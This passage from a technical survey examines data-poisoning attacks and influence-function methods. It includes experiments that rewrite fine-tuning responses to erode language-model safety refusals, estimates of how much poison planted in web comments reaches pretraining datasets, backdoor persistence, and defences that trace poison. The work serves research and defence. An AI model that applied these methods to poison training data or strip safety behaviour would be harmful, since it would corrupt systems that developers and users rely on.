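With only 20 deletions, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction. Two values in the first column are slightly larger than that, but the corresponding rank correlations are 0.01 and −0.07, so a few extreme deletions probably account for them. The estimates predict the local response very well, but they do not consistently predict the effect of retraining, even though each retrained network started from the same initial parameters as the original.

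The first three parts caused most of the difference in every task, including one with a small language model. The linear approximation and the numerical solver usually contributed at most a tenth as much. For logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, all five parts were small. This fits Koh and Liang's success in poisoning a linear head on a frozen encoder.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers had assumed. They argue that this quantity is still useful for finding mislabelled examples and designing poison. The argument is weaker for poison, because poison has to work after full training. Attackers also usually edit many examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rose sharply when more examples were deleted at once.

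### How the error grows during training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, followed the training path to see where the prediction fails. They proved that convexity matters less than earlier work had assumed. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly altered loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence formula approximates its position. However, retraining may not end there.

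Suppose the victim trains twice with the same starting parameters and batches, and the second run gives one example a slightly higher weight $\epsilon$. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ at step $t$, and $m_t$ the gradient of that example's loss. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t-\eta\,m_t.$$

TracIn, a popular method that avoids the Hessian, adds up the terms $-\eta m_t$ and ignores the effect of earlier changes on later steps. For a single parameter with $m_t=-1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant curvature of −0.1, TracIn's sum after 100 steps is 10, while the true derivative is 17. After 1,000 steps, the sum is 100 and the derivative is about 210,000. Curvature changes during real training, but once the derivative is this large, a first-order estimate is accurate only for extremely small values of $\epsilon$.

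Schioppa and colleagues found that influence predictions for BERT and ResNet models became less accurate as training continued, even without any randomness. They recommend using influence functions to predict the effects of a few fine-tuning steps. The 2026 *Infusion* poisoning attack also weakened with longer retraining.

### Deleting and rewriting examples in language models

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested influence estimates on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention, using 300 questions with suitable refusals as the target. They then took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking: those estimated to strengthen abstention most and those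 estimated to weaken it most.

The researchers deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses while keeping the instructions. After each change, they fine-tuned the base model again with the same settings and data order. They measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable test questions the model declined to answer.

Influence functions describe deletion and reweighting more directly than other changes, but both had weak effects. These effects were not reliably larger than those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weights further or selecting more examples did not steadily increase the effects.

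Replacing the responses with refusals worked much better. The table gives abstention recall as a percentage.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

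Selecting examples by influence worked better than selecting them at random on all four models, and the effect of rewriting generally increased with the number of examples rewritten. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, although it did not predict the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. In three models, rewriting the lowest-ranked examples worked best, possibly because it also removed responses that taught the opposite behaviour. The models also became less accurate in choosing which questions to decline. When the researchers rewrote the lowest-ranked examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's declined questions that were actually unanswerable fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

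They repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo2-7B, this time replacing responses with compliant ones. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with the top examples and to 0.631 with random ones. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, selection made almost no difference: the score was 0.334 with the top examples and 0.346 with random ones.

These retraining results are strong evidence for using the estimates to select examples, but weaker evidence that a covert attack would work. The replacement responses came from fixed sets of generic refusals and compliant statements, which a person reading the data could easily notice. Keeping the data order fixed also removed a source of variation that a real attacker would face.

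Deletion can also fail when the examples are selected by methods other than influence functions. Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, selected fine-tuning examples with several such methods, including classifiers on a model's internal activations and a language model that read each document. Removing the selected examples often changed broad behaviours less effectively than removing random ones. One possible reason is that many of the remaining examples teach the same behaviour.

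### Why ranking is easier than predicting an edit

Inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful ranking. If three examples have true effects of 5, 2 and 1, estimates of 50, 20 and 10 put them in the right order. The simplest first-order score omits the inverse Hessian and takes the inner product of an example's gradient with the goal's gradient. If the loss curves equally in every direction, omitting the inverse Hessian changes all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the curvature is uneven, the order can change, but a researcher who needs only the most influential examples can tolerate many errors in the middle of the ranking.

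This helps explain a result from Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), who found in *Concept Influence* that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions at attribution and ran more than 20 times faster. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, that are known to induce misaligned behaviour, and filtered the data by attribution score. The approximations performed about as well as influence functions in many settings.

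Using curvature still helped in some tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared ways to select examples on OLMo2-1B and found that EK-FAC, which approximates curvature, produced larger and longer-lasting effects than plain gradient products, random selection and several other methods. The two studies used different interventions and had different goals, so we cannot tell from them when the extra computation is worthwhile in general.

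Predicting the effect of an edit is harder than ranking examples because the effect depends on the difference between two gradients. Suppose an example contributes 10 to the attacker's goal before an edit and 9 afterwards, a change of −1. Estimates of 9.5 before and 9.9 after are both within 10% of the true values, but together they predict a gain of 0.4. Either estimate would still correctly rank the example above one that contributes 5. Optimising the edit makes this problem worse because the search tends to select edits whose benefit the formula overestimates.

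### Other seeds, architectures and training procedures

In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much the success of published attacks depended on their original settings. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in roughly its original setting, but in 51% when the victim's training included routine random flips and crops. When the researchers mirrored the target image after computing the poison, success fell to 7%. An attacker who wants a physical object misclassified would have this problem whenever the camera angle changed.

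They then compared six attacks under the same conditions, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8. For CIFAR-10, the attacker knew one encoder and poisoned 25 of the 2,500 images used to train a head. The victim used either that encoder or one with a different architecture. In separate tests, the victim trained a whole network from random parameters on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of which were poisoned. The table gives success rates in percent.

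| Attack | CIFAR-10, known encoder | CIFAR-10, other encoders | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known encoder | TinyImageNet, other encoders | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 32.0 |
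| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by about nine-tenths when the victim used a different encoder. Knowing the encoder mattered more than the choice of attack, since no attack exceeded 10.5% on an encoder the attacker did not know.

On TinyImageNet networks trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32%). A difference of three successes could easily be chance, so it is uncertain whether Bullseye Polytope is the stronger attack in this setting.

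An attacker can try to reduce the dependence on one set of parameters by optimising for the least favourable model nearby. This is the idea of sharpness-aware poisoning, a method from 2024. Instead of maximising $A(\theta)$ at the surrogate's parameters, the attacker maximises

$$\min_{\|v\|\le\rho}A(\theta+v)\;\approx\;A(\theta)-\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta A(\theta)\|.$$

For example, let $\rho=0.05$. A poison with an objective of 0.9 and a gradient of length 5 scores 0.65, while one with an objective of 0.8 and a gradient of length 1 scores 0.75. The attacker therefore prefers the second, whose effect changes less when the parameters change. This could help the poison work when the seed changes, but there is no guarantee for another architecture, whose parameters are not a small change from the surrogate's, or for a network whose parameters end up far from the surrogate's after training.

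Influence rankings for language models have transferred better than these image poisons. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, whereas random selections would share about 2.5%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also used the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting those examples generally remained much more effective than rewriting random ones. The researchers replaced whole responses, and the meaning of a refusal does not depend on one model's parameters, unlike the effect of a small pixel change.

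The training procedure also affects how well the more exact methods work. The 2025 attack by Engstrom and colleagues, which differentiated through the whole training run, lost about 30% of its effect when the victim used an ordinary training procedure.

### From a web page to a training set

Most poisoning experiments put the poison directly into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much poison would reach the training set through public comments on websites. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, then ran the text through the software used to curate an open language-model dataset.

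Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages with comments, language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability that an attempted insertion on a random page reaches the final dataset:

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.288\times0.404\times0.471\approx0.0013.$$

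The estimate is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the same dataset. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a short comment can get through with an otherwise acceptable article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often (7.2% compared with 5.5%).

By this estimate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get poison into 250 of them. In 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents installed a gibberish backdoor, but those documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, so 250 such comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words and might not be enough to install the same backdoor.

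The researchers did not post anything on live websites, where moderation and protection against automated accounts could block many real attempts, so the estimate may be too high. The results also depend on how the poison is delivered and what type it is. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the dataset because the crawler saves pages before the advertisements load. Rewriting web text with a language model before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the poison that made false or biased claims.

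In a separate experiment, the researchers put such claims directly into pre-training data to make models prefer one company to another. With 0.001% of the data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the rate was 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Even with 100 times as much poison, the fine-tuned model reached only 54.0%. Smaller models kept more of the effect after fine-tuning.

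Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their 2026 experiments on agents, where backdoors from pre-training survived further clean training and worked best on the largest model. The type of behaviour may explain the difference, because fine-tuning can change how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but clean data may contain no example of the correct response to a rare trigger.

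These survival figures are for natural-looking text that was not optimised against a surrogate. They do not apply to the nonsensical text in *Winter Soldier*, which a standard quality filter would remove. An attacker who includes readability in the outer problem might get text past the filter, but would have fewer texts to choose from.

### Tracing poison after training

If poison gets through, a defender can use influence estimates to rank the training examples that may have caused the model's misbehaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2026) takes an input that the poison affects, transforms it to break its connection with the poison, and looks for training examples whose influence on it drops sharply. The influence of clean examples should drop less, because the transformed input keeps many of its ordinary features. The defender needs only a ranking, so the estimates can be useful even if they do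 not accurately predict the results of retraining.

Tracing has been less reliable in language models. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which three common influence methods performed poorly at finding harmful data and backdoors. Vitel and Chhabra think part of the problem is how researchers combine scores from different layers, because adding them lets positive and negative scores cancel and lets one layer with large values dominate. In their tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the middle attention layers were the most useful, and combining ranks or votes often worked better than averaging scores. But they were looking for artificially corrupted labels, which may be easier to find than poison designed to resemble good data.

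Even an accurate ranking may leave enough poisoned documents for the attack to work. If a defender removes 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents, 500 remain, twice the number that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. The defender must also retrain the model to find out whether the removal worked.

### What a weak attack proves about a defence

If poison still works after the victim filters the data and retrains, the defence has failed against at least that attack, whichever approximation was used to make the poison. A failed attack is harder to interpret because the defence may have stopped it, or the poison may have been weak to begin with.

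To separate these explanations, the tester must first run the same attack without the defence. For example, gradient cancelling barely lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy in the comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, which involved no defence, so almost any defence tested against it would have looked successful.

An attack that works well on an undefended model can fail against a defence that the attacker ignored when making the poison. In the 2020 gradient-matching experiments, random crops and flips stopped most attacks until the attacker included the same distortions in the optimisation. Testing only the attacks made without those distortions would have greatly overestimated the protection.

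A failed attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. An upper limit requires a mathematical bound over every poison the attacker's budget allows, such as the one Moreira Costa and colleagues computed for small logistic regressions. Testing a defence against several different attacks can make it more credible, but the attacks may share a weakness if they all ignore how training changes the model's representations.

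### The method families compared

The table combines these results with the retraining tests of the main attacks. Some methods, such as influence functions and kernels, predict a result that can be compared with the result of retraining. For the others, the last column gives the effect measured after retraining. The figures can't be used to rank the methods because tasks and budgets differ.

| Method family | What it replaces | New training runs while making the poison | Largest model tested with poison | Estimate or effect compared with retraining |
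|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation through the whole run | Only the victim's unknown random seed | One per update, plus reruns | ResNet-9 | 14-point drop in accuracy, or 10 points with ordinary training |
| Truncated unrolling | Most of the training path | Short stretches on 24 models in MetaPoison | ResNet-18 | 42.5% success, where gradient matching reached 90% |
| Implicit hypergradient with a warm start | Full retraining between updates | None from scratch; one model keeps training | ResNet-34 | 4.42-point drop in accuracy |
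| Influence functions | All training after one clean run | None | 8 million parameters for optimised edits; 7 billion for rewriting selected examples | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.45 for single deletions on MNIST |
| Gradient matching | The inverse Hessian and the later training path | None | 1.4 billion parameters | 45% success on the surrogate's architecture and 8% on VGG11 |
| Feature collision and polytopes | Training, by a target position in the representation | None | VGG16 | 0% to 44% success from scratch in the common benchmark |
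| Gradient cancelling | The path to chosen parameters | None after choosing the parameters | ResNet-34 | 13.22-point drop, compared with 24.77 at the chosen parameters |
| Neural tangent kernels | Training, by a closed formula | None, or one clean run | ResNet-50 | With one poisoned image, 85.2% predicted success and 11.0% actual success |
| Fixed construction for encoders | The later head and the attacker's simulation of training | None | Image encoder trained on TinyImageNet | 40% to 100% success, depending on the later task |
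| Unoptimised documents | The whole outer optimisation | None | 13 billion parameters | No estimate to compare; 250 documents installed a gibberish backdoor |
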